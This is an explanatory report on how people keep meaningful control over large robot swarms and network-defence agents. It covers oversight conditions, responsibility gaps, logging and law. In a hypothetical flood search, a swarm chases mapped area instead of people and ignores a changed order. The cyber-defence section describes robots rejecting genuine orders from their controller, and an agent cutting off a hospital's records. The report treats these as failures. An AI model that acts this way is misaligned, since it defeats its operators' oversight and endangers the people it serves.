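# Meaningful human control of large robot swarms in search and rescue and cyber defence

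## What a robot swarm is and what makes human control meaningful

A robot swarm is a large group of robots that coordinate mainly through local rules and messages, not through a person steering each one. Engineers develop swarms of drones, boats and ground vehicles for work spread over a wide area, such as searching a flooded town for survivors. The mission commander sets the mission's purpose and limits and authorises the deployment, and the operator supervises the swarm while it works. Neither can direct every robot, so they have to control the swarm in some other way. Human-swarm interaction is the study and design of how people command, monitor and correct swarms.

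*Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015), the first survey of human-swarm interaction, attributes a swarm's coordination to "local control laws", under which each robot acts on its own state and on what it senses nearby, including its neighbours. The number of robots matters less than how they coordinate. *Robotic Swarms* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a brief from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, notes that a swarm could in theory have anywhere from two robots to thousands, and that there is no generally agreed definition.

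### Local rules and group behaviour

The robots in a swarm coordinate with one another. Ten drones flown by ten pilots are a fleet, because each drone goes where its pilot sends it and the pilots keep the drones from colliding. A drone light show is more like a swarm, since hundreds of aircraft move together without pilots, but software plans their flight paths before take-off, so the drones don't need to coordinate in flight. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) uses the name "proto-swarms" for groups that attack together without coordinating among themselves.

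Zhou and Hunt (2026) write in *Facultative Swarming* that central planning produces efficient plans that engineers can verify, and they cite warehouses where one planner routes hundreds of robots. But central planning works poorly when radio links fail or become congested. In a swarm, each robot runs the same program separately, so the group can carry on after losing a member or its link to base. Zhou and Hunt propose combining the two approaches in systems that follow a central planner while communications are good and switch to local rules, all together or region by region, when they are not.

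A simple flocking rule shows how local coordination works. Each robot moves away from any neighbour that comes too close. Otherwise it turns towards the average heading of the robots at middle distance and moves towards those farther away so as not to lose them. The robots have no explicit instruction to form a flock. Couzin and colleagues modelled animal groups in this way, with adjustable distances for repulsion, alignment and attraction. According to Kolling and colleagues, the model produces four group patterns, including a rotating ring and two forms of parallel travel. The pattern depends on the distances and on how the group starts out.

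Such patterns are emergent behaviour, meaning group behaviour that arises from many local interactions and is not programmed into any single robot. The definition in *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) also includes feedback between the robots and their surroundings, so a wall or a narrow street can help cause the behaviour.

Under the alignment rule, turning one robot may not turn the swarm. In a swarm of a hundred robots flying due north, each robot averages its own heading with those of six neighbours. An operator turns one robot 60 degrees to the east and lets go. At the next update, that robot averages its heading of 60 degrees with six of zero and returns to about 9 degrees. Its neighbours also turn about 9 degrees, then lose most of that turn as they average with their own neighbours. If everyone keeps the same neighbours and influence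 runs both ways, the swarm settles 0.6 degrees off its old course, which is 60 degrees shared among a hundred robots. If the operator instead holds the robot on its new heading, it may slowly draw the others round, or it may fly out of range and leave them behind.

An operator can therefore do more by acting on the group, for instance by changing the alignment distance on every robot at once. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli go further and call direct control of individual units counterproductive and most likely impossible. The drawback is that the swarm is harder to predict. Hälterlein (2025), in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, argues that a robot swarm modelled on nature inherits the risks of natural swarms along with their adaptability, because nobody can simply infer its next behaviour from its last. Verbruggen describes a trade-off in which decentralised swarms resist communication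 failures best but are harder to predict than centralised ones. A disaster zone with broken radio masts calls for a decentralised swarm.

### What the operator has to keep up with

A human operator is still useful when a swarm can run itself. According to Kolling and colleagues, the operator's job is to spot where the automation falls short, supply information that the robots' sensors cannot gather, and tell the swarm when the goals change. An example of such information is a neighbour's call to the fire service about a family in a cellar. Barca, in *A review of human swarm interaction*, adds that the operator can take responsibility for decisions when the swarm undertakes high-risk tasks.

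The operator's ability to do any of this depends heavily on workload and situation awareness. Workload is the demand a task places on a person's attention, thinking, senses and body. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An operator may see that twelve drones have stopped above a car park without understanding that they have lost satellite positioning or foreseeing that their batteries will run out in six minutes.

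Reducing operators' workload does not reliably increase their awareness. Verbruggen notes that supervising is less tiring than steering but can be boring, and an operator who suddenly has to take over needs time to work out what state the system is in. Automation can also add to the workload, because someone has to watch it, interpret its output and catch its failures.

### From weapons to rescue

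The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where it was popularised by Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) called for a duty in international law to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control. People then used the phrase without specifying what humans should control. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* records that they took it to mean three different demands: control over a weapon system, over the system's critical functions or over each attack.

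Diplomats discussed meaningful human control for years in the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons without settling what it required. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* (Boardman and McNeish, 2024) lists many rival terms and finds no consensus. It also describes a newer worry in those talks, "nominal human control", where an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy a policy, and that person lacks the time, understanding or power to change what the system does.

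The Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define meaningful human control precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from weapons but argued that the same kind of control matters wherever life and physical integrity are at stake, and they analysed self-driving cars as a civil case. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) applies the idea to disaster response, where a swarm may search, map and detect hazards by itself, while people judge whom to rescue first, how much danger rescuers should accept and which uses would invade privacy. The study still has a military connection, since Longo wrote it for STEADFAST, a Dutch project that develops swarms for both soldiers and first responders.

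### Tracking and tracing

A person "in the loop" may do nothing but press a button when a light comes on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore define control by two necessary conditions on the whole system of people and machines. They adapt these from a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own.

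The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. The test is whether the system would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different. A system can produce good results and still fail this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that correctly told wolves from huskies, but did so by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

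Tracing requires at least one person who designs, deploys or operates the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

A hypothetical search of a town after an earthquake shows how a mission can meet both conditions. The mission commander tells the swarm to search a school first. When word comes that the children are safe, the commander changes the order and the drones move on to a block of flats, marking on the map the rooms they could not see into. The commander has trained with the swarm, knows that its heat cameras miss people under thick rubble, and expects to be held responsible for the search.

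Now suppose the software rewards each drone for the area it maps. The drones drift towards open fields, which are quick to cover, and a new order about the flats barely alters their course. Tracing holds because the chief engineer understands the fault exactly and accepts the blame. Tracking still fails, since the swarm responds to the area mapped rather than to the reason for the mission, which was to find people.

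In another town the drones follow every change of priority and the search goes well in clear air. The supplier's engineers know that detection collapses in smoke, but they assume the fire service is responsible for checking the conditions. The mission commander accepts responsibility for the search but believes the drones can see through smoke. Nothing has gone wrong, and the tracking condition is met, but the tracing condition is not, because no single person both understands the drones' limits and accepts responsibility for the search. Longo relaxes this requirement by letting "a responsible human or institution" hold the understanding. That suits the way emergency services work, but it could also mean that the smoke case meets the tracing condition, since the supplier and the fire service might count as one institution that knew everything.

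A commander who knowingly sends a swarm to do something wrong can satisfy both conditions, so meeting them does not make a mission good. The reasons a system tracks may also be those of its designers or of lawmakers rather than the operator's own.

### What the person needs

Tracking and tracing describe a whole system and do not specify what the person at the screen must be able to do. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) addresses that question. It treats "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as synonyms and assumes that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. On its account, a person is effective if and only if they meet four conditions, the first three of which together amount to moral responsibility. The right-hand column below applies all four to an operator whose only task is to press "approve".

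| Condition | What the person needs | How an approver may lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An available action that really changes the system or its effects | The swarm goes ahead whatever the operator presses |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation, the system and the effects of each option | The screen shows a recommendation but not what the sensors missed |
| Self-control | The ability to decide on any available course and carry it through, which includes staying attentive | After hours of identical prompts, the operator presses by habit |
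| Fitting intentions | The will to reduce risk while giving due weight to other interests | Every refusal means writing a report, so the operator wants the queue empty |

Sterz and colleagues call a choice that only seems to make a difference, such as pressing a stop button that does not work, a "pseudo-option". They also argue that effectiveness comes in degrees and that the threshold depends on the setting. An operator needs only enough knowledge to do the job.

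Longo describes the job of an approver in remote triage, where drones help sort casualties by urgency. The operator sees a category and a confidence score for each person, but the score may be based on a poor measurement. In a 2023 study by Mösch and colleagues, which Longo cites, heart-rate readings from a drone were off by 14.3 beats per minute overall, and a third of the recordings gave no usable result. The score hides such problems, and the log records that the operator approved the category but not how doubtful it was.

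*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how people's sense of responsibility changes when an AI narrows their choices. 274 participants watched ten short videos of a delivery drone in trouble. For each video, they had seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI left six, four, two or one of the actions selectable, depending on the group. The right action was always selectable except in the last round, when every action ended in a crash. Afterwards, people with only one selectable action felt less responsible than the other groups, and reported less knowledge of the situation and a weaker causal link to the crash. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six selectable actions.

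The single-action group also chose more accurately, which was inevitable because the AI was designed to be right. The experiment offers little reassurance about an AI that errs, since participants rejected every option in fewer than 2 percent of decisions across the four groups, and in about 3 percent in the single-action group. The study measured felt responsibility in online volunteers who watched one simulated drone, so it provides little direct evidence about trained crews with a swarm. Still, it suggests that a designer can remove bad options without making the human's role meaningless, provided a real choice remains. An approver who has time to think, a second source of information and the ability to issue a refusal that the swarm obeys could meet all four conditions.

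### The objection that nobody can be that informed

Longo objects that the dominant accounts tie responsibility to an idealised form of control, in which a person can always intervene knowingly, deliberately and with full situation awareness. Nobody supervising a hundred drones over a burning town could do that. Boardman and McNeish list similar practical obstacles: communication links fail, events move faster than people can react, and there may be more machines than anyone can watch. They propose that people exercise control earlier, by setting limits before launch on where and when the machines operate and how they behave.

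Longo proposes a different standard, drawing on the philosopher Maureen Sie, who compares moral agency to taking part in traffic. Drivers do not deliberate over every movement, but they count as responsible because they generally notice what matters, react as their role requires and can answer for their driving. Applied to a swarm, the standard is whether operators can recognise relevant reasons, respond to them within their role, and remain answerable over time through feedback and review. Longo calls this capacity "response-ability".

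It leads to fairly concrete demands. The display should show evidence both for and against the swarm's suggestion. Operators should know their role at any moment, for instance that they are now the gatekeeper for a decision. Logs should record the outcome and the reasons available at the time, so that reviewers can tell whether an operator was overloaded, broke a rule, or had reasonable grounds to disagree with the rule.

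The objection is too strong as a criticism of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who say outright that control does not require someone close to the event in space or time. It applies better to the view, held by some critics of autonomous weapons, that a human must decide shortly before each attack. Longo also keeps tracking and tracing as the test for the wider organisation, so response-ability works best as a standard for the operator's part in it. Even for the operator it is not enough, because a later review may improve the next search but cannot help a casualty the drones have already missed. Limits set in advance and a working means of intervention are therefore still necessary. Longo offers the design advice as working hypotheses drawn from the literature and reports no trial of it.

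### Two meanings of cyber defence

Cyber defence of a robot swarm means protecting the robots, their sensors and their radio links from attack. An intruder might forge the operator's commands or feed the robots false sensor data. Zhou and Hunt suggest that robots that detect anomalous orders could reject the central controller and rely on agreement among themselves instead. This creates another problem for human control, because the robots can also reject a genuine order that looks unusual.

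The term can also refer to teams of software agents that protect computer networks. In autonomous cyber defence, these agents detect attacks and respond without a person choosing each action. There are no robots, but the questions of supervision are similar because the agents are numerous and act faster than a person can follow. For example, an agent that disconnects a hospital server at night may stop an intruder but also cut staff off from their patients' records. Someone has to decide beforehand which machines the agent may disconnect, and someone on duty has to be able to see why it acted and reverse the action.

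## Deciding what people must decide and who answers for it

Before any drone takes off, a team planning a flood search has to settle which decisions people must make. A swarm makes thousands of small choices an hour, and most of them do not need a person, so the rule "keep a human in the loop" is little help. Longo proposes leaving technical tasks to the swarm and moral judgements to people. This is a sensible start, but many decisions are both technical and moral. For example, choosing which street to search next is a navigation task, but it can also determine who waits longest for rescue.

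### Listing and sorting the decisions

The team can walk through the mission from launch to landing and write down each point where a different choice would change what happens to someone. The list should include choices that engineers have already built into the software. For example, somebody chose the heat reading at which the software marks a warm shape as a person months before the flood, and that number determines how many survivors the search will miss and how many false alarms it will follow up.

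Four questions then sort the list:

1. How much moral weight does the decision carry, in lives, injuries, privacy or fairness?
2. Can anyone undo it, and how quickly?
3. How much time is there before it has to take effect?
4. Would the operator know more than the swarm at that moment?

Moral weight and knowledge mainly affect who should make a decision, while time and reversibility affect when it should be made. If a morally weighty decision leaves only two seconds to act, a person still has to make it by setting a rule in advance.

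Any decision left to the operator must also meet Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight. Boardman and McNeish's six dimensions of human control partly overlap with these conditions, but they add two explicit checks on whether the operator has time to decide and act and whether the operator can predict how the system will behave. An operator who falls well short on these checks should not have the decision, however important it is, until the design or staffing improves.

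### Four ways to share a decision

The swarm can act alone, act within limits that people set beforehand, act unless someone vetoes, or wait for approval.

Letting the robots act alone suits fast and routine decisions. It requires none of the operator's attention and still works if the radio link is lost. But every robot runs the same program, so one mistake can appear all over the search at once while nobody is looking for it.

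Setting limits before a mission lets the commander think without time pressure. The commander can draw a boundary, set an end time, forbid certain actions and say when the swarm must abort. Verbruggen compares how two American weapon systems handle such limits. For the Aegis naval system, commanders write a doctrine for each mission that restricts what the system may do in particular situations, while operators of the Patriot missile system choose from pre-programmed modes. Some analysts conclude that Aegis reflects the commander's intent and Patriot that of its designers and testers. A rescue swarm with only three factory settings would likewise reflect the intent of its designers and testers. Limits cover only what somebody foresaw, and Boardman and McNeish hold that control in advance is meaningful only if it allows for moral, ethical and legal contingencies.

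If the operator is too slow to respond, a veto rule lets a proposed action go ahead and an approval rule holds it, though the two may look alike on the screen. Suppose forty drones each send the operator one proposal every ten minutes, or 240 an hour in total. If a proper check takes twenty seconds, the operator can check only 180 of them. The other 60 go ahead unseen under a veto rule, while under an approval rule they wait and the queue grows by 60 every hour. A veto therefore suits decisions where delay does more harm than an occasional mistake, and approval suits those where a mistake does more harm than the wait.

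Neither requiring approval nor allowing a veto works if the prompts come too often. Longo cites work by Ben Green suggesting that human-in-the-loop requirements can encourage rubber-stamping and move responsibility from designers and institutions to frontline staff. If the link to the operator is lost, a system that acts unless vetoed will act alone, and one that waits for approval won't act. The team therefore has to choose the fallback for each decision before launch.

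### A flood search, decision by decision

The table applies the four questions to a hypothetical search of a flooded town. Another team could reasonably fill in some cells differently.

| Decision | Moral weight | Can anyone undo it? | Time | Who knows more | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route choice | Low | Yes, at the next turn | Seconds | Swarm | Acts alone |
| Collision avoidance | High | No | A second or two | Swarm | Acts alone |
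| Search area | High | Partly, but lost time stays lost | Minutes | Mission commander | Acts within limits |
| Entering private property | Medium | No, once someone has seen the footage | About a minute | Varies by house | Acts unless vetoed |
| Ranking casualties | Very high | Only if the order changes in time | Minutes | Swarm has the overview, people have the context | Waits for approval |
| Risking a responder | Very high | No | Minutes | Mission commander and crew | Waits for approval |

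Collision avoidance shows why the moral weight of a decision cannot alone determine whether a person must make it. Two drones 40 metres apart, each flying towards the other at 10 metres a second, will meet in two seconds, which is too little time for anyone to approve a turn. People exercise their judgement when they choose and test the separation distances and make the drones give way to a rescue helicopter.

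When a whole swarm chooses its own routes, the result can be a ranking of casualties that nobody approved, even though route choice by a single drone is harmless. If the software prefers wide streets with a good radio signal, people in narrow lanes will be the last to appear on the map. Longo warns that being visible to the system can come to determine who is eligible for rescue. One remedy is to let the swarm choose its routes but require that no inhabited block wait longer than, say, half an hour for a first pass.

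The commander draws the boundary of the search area and sets the order of districts, because the commander has the emergency calls and knows where the care homes are. The swarm divides up the work. However, water moves, and a drone may pick up a cry for help just outside the boundary. The limits can therefore allow a short excursion to confirm a sighting, which the drone reports to the operator.

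Of the six decisions, entering private property is the hardest to settle. A camera drone flying through a bedroom window is a serious intrusion, which is a reason to require an operator's approval. But a person in the attic may have very little time, and most people there would want the drone to come in. If the sensors already suggest that someone is inside, a veto seems right, with perhaps thirty seconds for the operator to object. Otherwise the drone should wait for approval. If it has no link to the operator, it should stay outside unless the commander has approved entry on that street in advance. National law on entering homes may be stricter.

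Someone with medical training must approve the ranking of casualties, because any ranking rule reflects a judgement about who should come first. The Aerial Remote Triage System, which Longo describes, puts major bleeding, walking, consciousness and signs of life in a fixed order, and has a violet category for cases in which it would be unethical to declare a death remotely. Approval becomes a bottleneck when one medic is responsible for forty casualties. The rescue can continue while the medic decides if the boats keep following the last approved order and the drones keep reporting every new casualty.

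The mission commander, not the operator, should decide whether to send a crew into fast water. A drone can measure the current, but not how tired a crew is after twenty hours awake. The crew should keep any right it already has to refuse.

### Four responsibility gaps

Specifying which decisions people must make does not guarantee that anyone will answer for them. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people can neither fully predict nor control a machine that learns. Because blame requires knowledge and control, he concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that no one can be blamed for what they do. He called this the responsibility gap. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) reply that there are at least four gaps, and that machines that do not learn can also create them.

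Suppose the swarm marks a terrace of houses as searched, and a man dies in one of the attics. The developer had tested the detector on the roofs in the test set, the supplier had sent out an update that passed its checks, and the operator's map showed the street as complete. Each has a legitimate excuse. If nobody deserves the blame, there is a culpability gap. Philosophers called this "the problem of many hands" long before AI, but opaque software makes it worse because it is harder to show that anyone could have foreseen the failure.

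A moral accountability gap arises when people cannot explain their part in what happened. The man's daughter asks the operator why nobody came, and the operator can only answer that the street had turned green. She is owed an explanation even if she does not want anyone punished. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci illustrate this gap with a doctor who cannot explain an AI-assisted diagnosis to a patient.

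The public accountability gap concerns officials' duty to explain themselves to a forum such as a council or a court. For example, an inquiry might ask the fire service how its software decides that a house is "searched", and the service might not know because a contractor wrote the rule and treats it as a trade secret. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, digital systems move discretion from officials who meet the public to software specialists and data analysts, whose work is much harder to scrutinise. They cite Virginia Eubanks's account of private contractors in American welfare programmes who could not or would not disclose why their systems had failed.

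All of this comes after the death, but the active responsibility gap opens earlier, when the people who could prevent harm do not know that it is their job, or lack the ability or motivation to do it. Nobody checked whether the cameras could detect a person under a roof. One engineer thought that was the customer's job. Another was worried about it, but had no time in the schedule to check and did not want to delay the delivery.

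Some philosophers think worries about culpability gaps are exaggerated. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and that society accepts this if engineers took all reasonable precautions and kept the risk as low as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are tolerable, but reply that nobody has settled what counts as "reasonable precautions" for AI. Their reply is strong for rescue swarms, because swarm builders lack most of the detailed codes and long history of failures that bridge builders can learn from.

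Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also doubt that any single fix is enough. Explainable software may help the operator answer the daughter, but it doesn't help an engineer under pressure to ship. A law that makes the supplier pay regardless of fault compensates the family but doesn't give them an explanation.

### The moral crumple zone

When responsibility is hard to assign, people often blame whoever was closest to the failure. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of a human operator who had only limited control over it.

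Elish's main historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and the water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

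Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Elish does not deny that the operators made things worse, but the pipe had been giving trouble for weeks, the managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down, and the designers had left out the one gauge the operators needed. The presidential commission on the accident recommended more attention to how people and control rooms work together, but also stated in its report that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor, "except for human failures".

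Elish sees the same risk in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Elish picked these cases to illustrate a pattern, so they cannot show how common it is, and operators are sometimes really at fault. Still, the attic death would fit the pattern fairly well, because the log would record that the operator closed the street but not that a test of the detector was missing.

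A planning team can look for crumple zones in advance by asking, for each decision on its list, who would be blamed if things went wrong and who could actually have changed the outcome. If these are different people, the team has to reassign either the authority or the responsibility.

### Duties and records

Longo sketches a matrix of roles on the principle that responsibility should match actual ability and authority. The version below adapts it to the flood search.

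| Role | Main duties | Record to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Designers | Show uncertainty honestly, test in realistic conditions, state what the swarm cannot detect, make overrides work | Design reviews, test results including failures, software versions, list of known limits |
| Operator | Watch the swarm, interpret its output, intervene or override, report doubts | Interventions and refusals with brief reasons, problems reported, handover notes |
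| Mission commander | Set the purpose, boundaries and acceptable risks, approve the weightiest decisions, authorise deployment | Signed authorisation, limits and any changes to them, reasons for risking a crew, debrief |
| Organisation | Train and staff the team, buy suitable equipment, assign the roles, investigate failures | Procedures, training records, contracts, audits, changes made after each review |

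The designers' and the organisation's records matter most for the attic death, because they exist before the mission and can show who knew about the untested roofs. Contracts are particularly important, because a fire service that buys a swarm without securing access to its test results and decision rules creates a gap in public accountability.

Every decision on the list, such as whether to send a boat into the current, should belong to one named role rather than to a team, even if several people advise. Responsibility for the system as a whole can realistically be shared. Boardman and McNeish add that an organisation should reassess its systems when it connects them to others, and should give staff a way to report mistakes and any loss of human control. Both are easy to overlook in a crisis, for example when a second agency arrives with its own drones.

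### Logs that reveal tampering

After a death, everyone who keeps a log has some reason to wish it different. A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible. Its usual building block is a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint, such that finding different data with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. The system computes each fingerprint from the new record and the fingerprint before it:

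$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, r_n)$$

Here $r_n$ is the new record, $h_{n-1}$ the previous fingerprint and $H$ the hash function. If someone alters record 50, fingerprint 50 no longer matches, nor do any later ones. A person who controls the whole log could recompute the chain, so the system should regularly send its latest fingerprint to someone outside the organisation, such as an inspectorate. In a swarm, each drone can keep its own chain and pass its latest fingerprint to its neighbours. If a drone sinks, its records may be lost, but the fingerprints its neighbours hold can still show that those records existed.

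This only protects the log from later editing. It can't correct a false entry or recover an event that the software never recorded, so the log's contents matter more than the cryptography. For the attic, an inquiry would need the detector's raw output and software version, the picture on the operator's screen, the time the operator had, and any warning about roofs. An entry reading "street closed by operator, 14:02" would be almost no use to the inquiry, even if it were tamper-evident.

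Detailed logs also raise privacy concerns because they contain footage of people's homes and, if the system monitors operators' workload, data about the operators' bodies. Longo warns of "function creep", in which an employer collects such data to prevent overload and later uses it in decisions about promotion or discipline. The organisation should decide before the mission who may read the logs, for what purpose, and when to delete them.

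### Being able to contest a decision

Contestability means that people can challenge what a system does and get it changed. Longo suggests that meaningful human control may be incomplete without it. An operator might challenge an unreliable sensor, a false detection or an unexplained change in the swarm's autonomy. Residents might challenge the search order or the footage of their homes, and some will need help from a community organisation.

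An explanation is not enough for this, because a displayed reason for closing the street does not help if the operator cannot reopen it. Someone must review each challenge and be able to order a remedy. During the search this has to be quick, so the operator marks the street as doubtful, a drone goes back, and people can settle who was right later. Afterwards, a household could ask when and why a drone entered its home, and have the footage deleted. A neighbourhood that was searched last could ask what rule set the search order. Both challenges would come too late to save the man in the attic, but the neighbourhood's challenge might lead to a better rule before the next flood.

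A flood of complaints, some of them malicious, could pull drones away from people in danger. This risk is a reason to let outsiders add information during a mission but not redirect the swarm themselves.

### European law on AI in emergencies

The European Union's AI Act puts the strictest duties on "high-risk" systems and lists high-risk uses in Annex III. The entry on emergencies, which the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) repeat, covers AI intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid or set priorities among dispatches, and to triage emergency patients. A swarm that ranks flood casualties for the rescue boats would very probably count as high-risk.

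A swarm that only looks for people might not be classed as high-risk. The GeoAI and the Law Newsletter reports an example from the guidelines that the Commission does not regard as high-risk, in which drone or satellite images help rescuers find people in vast uninhabited areas without using biometric data. The example does not settle the case of a flooded town, where people live, but it shows that the classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do. A software update that adds casualty ranking to a mapping swarm could therefore change its legal status.

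Article 14 of the Act deals with human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text dated 27 July 2026, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
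- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

Article 14 does not require approval for each decision, so all four arrangements remain possible. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. This rule could affect a swarm that uses facial recognition to find missing people. The Act also gives some protection against moral crumple zones, because Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to ensure its overseers have competence, training, authority and support.

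None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The rules for Annex III systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. For AI built into products under EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Some older systems have a longer grace period, but Datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* notes that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A fire service buying a swarm today would be wise to write Article 14 into the contract, since the equipment will probably still be in use when the duties begin.

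### Rules for flying several drones, and the weapons talks

Aviation law determines whether one person may fly a swarm at all. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule for small civil drones, Part 107, forbids anyone to act as pilot of more than one at a time without a waiver. Public safety agencies can fly under a separate FAA certificate with its own conditions. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a rule for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, under which staff would oversee highly automated aircraft instead of steering each one.

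The European Union's drone rules, in Implementing Regulation 2019/947, sort flights by risk. A swarm that leaves its pilot's sight generally falls outside the lowest-risk "open" category, and its operator normally needs an authorisation from the national aviation authority based on a risk assessment. However, the EU's main aviation regulation does not cover search and rescue, firefighting and police flights by or for public authorities, unless a country chooses to include them. National law therefore often determines how many drones one person in a public fire service may supervise.

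The AI Act does not cover systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. No treaty specific to such weapons is in force. In 2023 the convention's member states asked their expert group to work out elements of a possible agreement and report to the review conference in 2026. Those talks do not govern a swarm that searches for flood victims, but they would matter if its owner armed it or used it to find targets.

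## Giving orders to many robots at once

Once a team has decided that the mission commander chooses the search area and the swarm chooses its routes, someone still has to tell the robots where to search. To send thirty drones over the north bank of a river, an operator could direct each one individually, draw a shape on a map, steer one drone and let the others follow, or give the instruction to a language model in words. These methods take very different amounts of work and fail in different ways.

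### Why group commands save effort

Suppose an operator needs ten seconds to pick a drone on the map, give it a destination and confirm. Sending out ten drones this way takes under two minutes, but sending out a hundred takes nearly seventeen, and the first ones will need new orders long before the last one leaves. A single order to the whole group takes ten seconds, however many drones are in the group.

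Some robots will still get stuck or lose their way, and the operator has to deal with those one at a time. The total time spent on commands is then roughly

$$T = ka + npb$$

Directing a swarm takes an operator an average time of $ka + pnb$, where $k$ is the number of group orders, $a$ the time each one takes, $n$ the number of robots, $p$ the share of them that need individual help, and $b$ the time it takes to help one. With five group orders of ten seconds each, and 2 percent of the robots needing thirty seconds of help, a swarm of ten takes 56 seconds, a swarm of a hundred takes 110, and a swarm of a thousand takes nearly eleven minutes. Group orders therefore keep the operator's effort nearly constant only while few robots need individual help.

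Becker, Ertel and McLurkin (2014), in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments*, studied swarm control with an online game that thousands of people played. They were interested in microscopic robots, which are too simple to take individual orders, so every simulated robot received the same push when the player pressed an arrow key. In one task, players used the swarm to push a large hexagon through an S-shaped maze. The number of robots varied from 1 to 500, while their total area and total pushing force stayed the same. Players finished fastest with about 130 robots, although the researchers had expected larger swarms to be faster.

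Another task asked players to arrange between one and ten robots into a set pattern, using a single obstacle to separate them. Completion time rose roughly in proportion to the number of robots. So the same few keys could move hundreds of robots as a mass, but putting each robot in its own place took more work for every robot added. The true increase may be steeper, because the website recorded only successful attempts, and these became rarer with more robots. The larger patterns also had a hole in the middle, which may have made them harder regardless of the number of robots.

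### Four ways to influence a swarm

Kolling, Sycara and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Swarm Interaction*, distinguish four basic kinds of command. In the most familiar, which comes from computer games, the operator drags a box around some robots and picks a behaviour for them, such as "stop", "spread out" or "come to this point". The robots stay selected as they move, so the operator can give them a second order without finding them again. But the operator must know where the robots are, and cannot select a drone that has lost its radio link, because it does not appear on the screen. The operator can also pick only behaviours that somebody has already programmed.

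Alternatively, the operator can change a parameter in the local rules that all the robots follow, such as their preferred spacing. This takes only one number, whatever the size of the swarm, but the result is hard to predict. For example, twenty drones might sweep a field side by side, 30 metres apart, each with a camera that covers a strip 40 metres wide. The operator raises the spacing to 50 metres to finish sooner. The line now stretches over nearly a kilometre, but the cameras miss a ten-metre strip between neighbouring drones. If the radios reach only 45 metres, the drones also lose contact with their neighbours and stop behaving as a line.

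A virtual beacon is a marker on the map with a range and a behaviour attached. Any robot that comes within range adopts the behaviour, so the operator does not need to know which robots are nearby. Beacons suit places where every robot should do the same thing, such as a gap between two power lines that each drone should cross slowly. However, until someone removes the beacon, it also affects robots passing through on other tasks. It also matters whether robots move towards the marker or away from it. When Becker and colleagues asked players to build a small pyramid of blocks with 16 robots, the median time was four times longer with a tool that repelled the robots than with one that attracted them.

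The operator can also steer one robot continuously and let the others follow it. Kolling and colleagues cite an experiment by Michael Goodrich's group in which these leaders were better than "predators", which the other robots avoided, at steering a flock that stayed together, but predators could split the flock into groups. The operator must attend to the leader throughout the movement, and the leader may still leave the others behind.

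### Selecting robots or placing beacons

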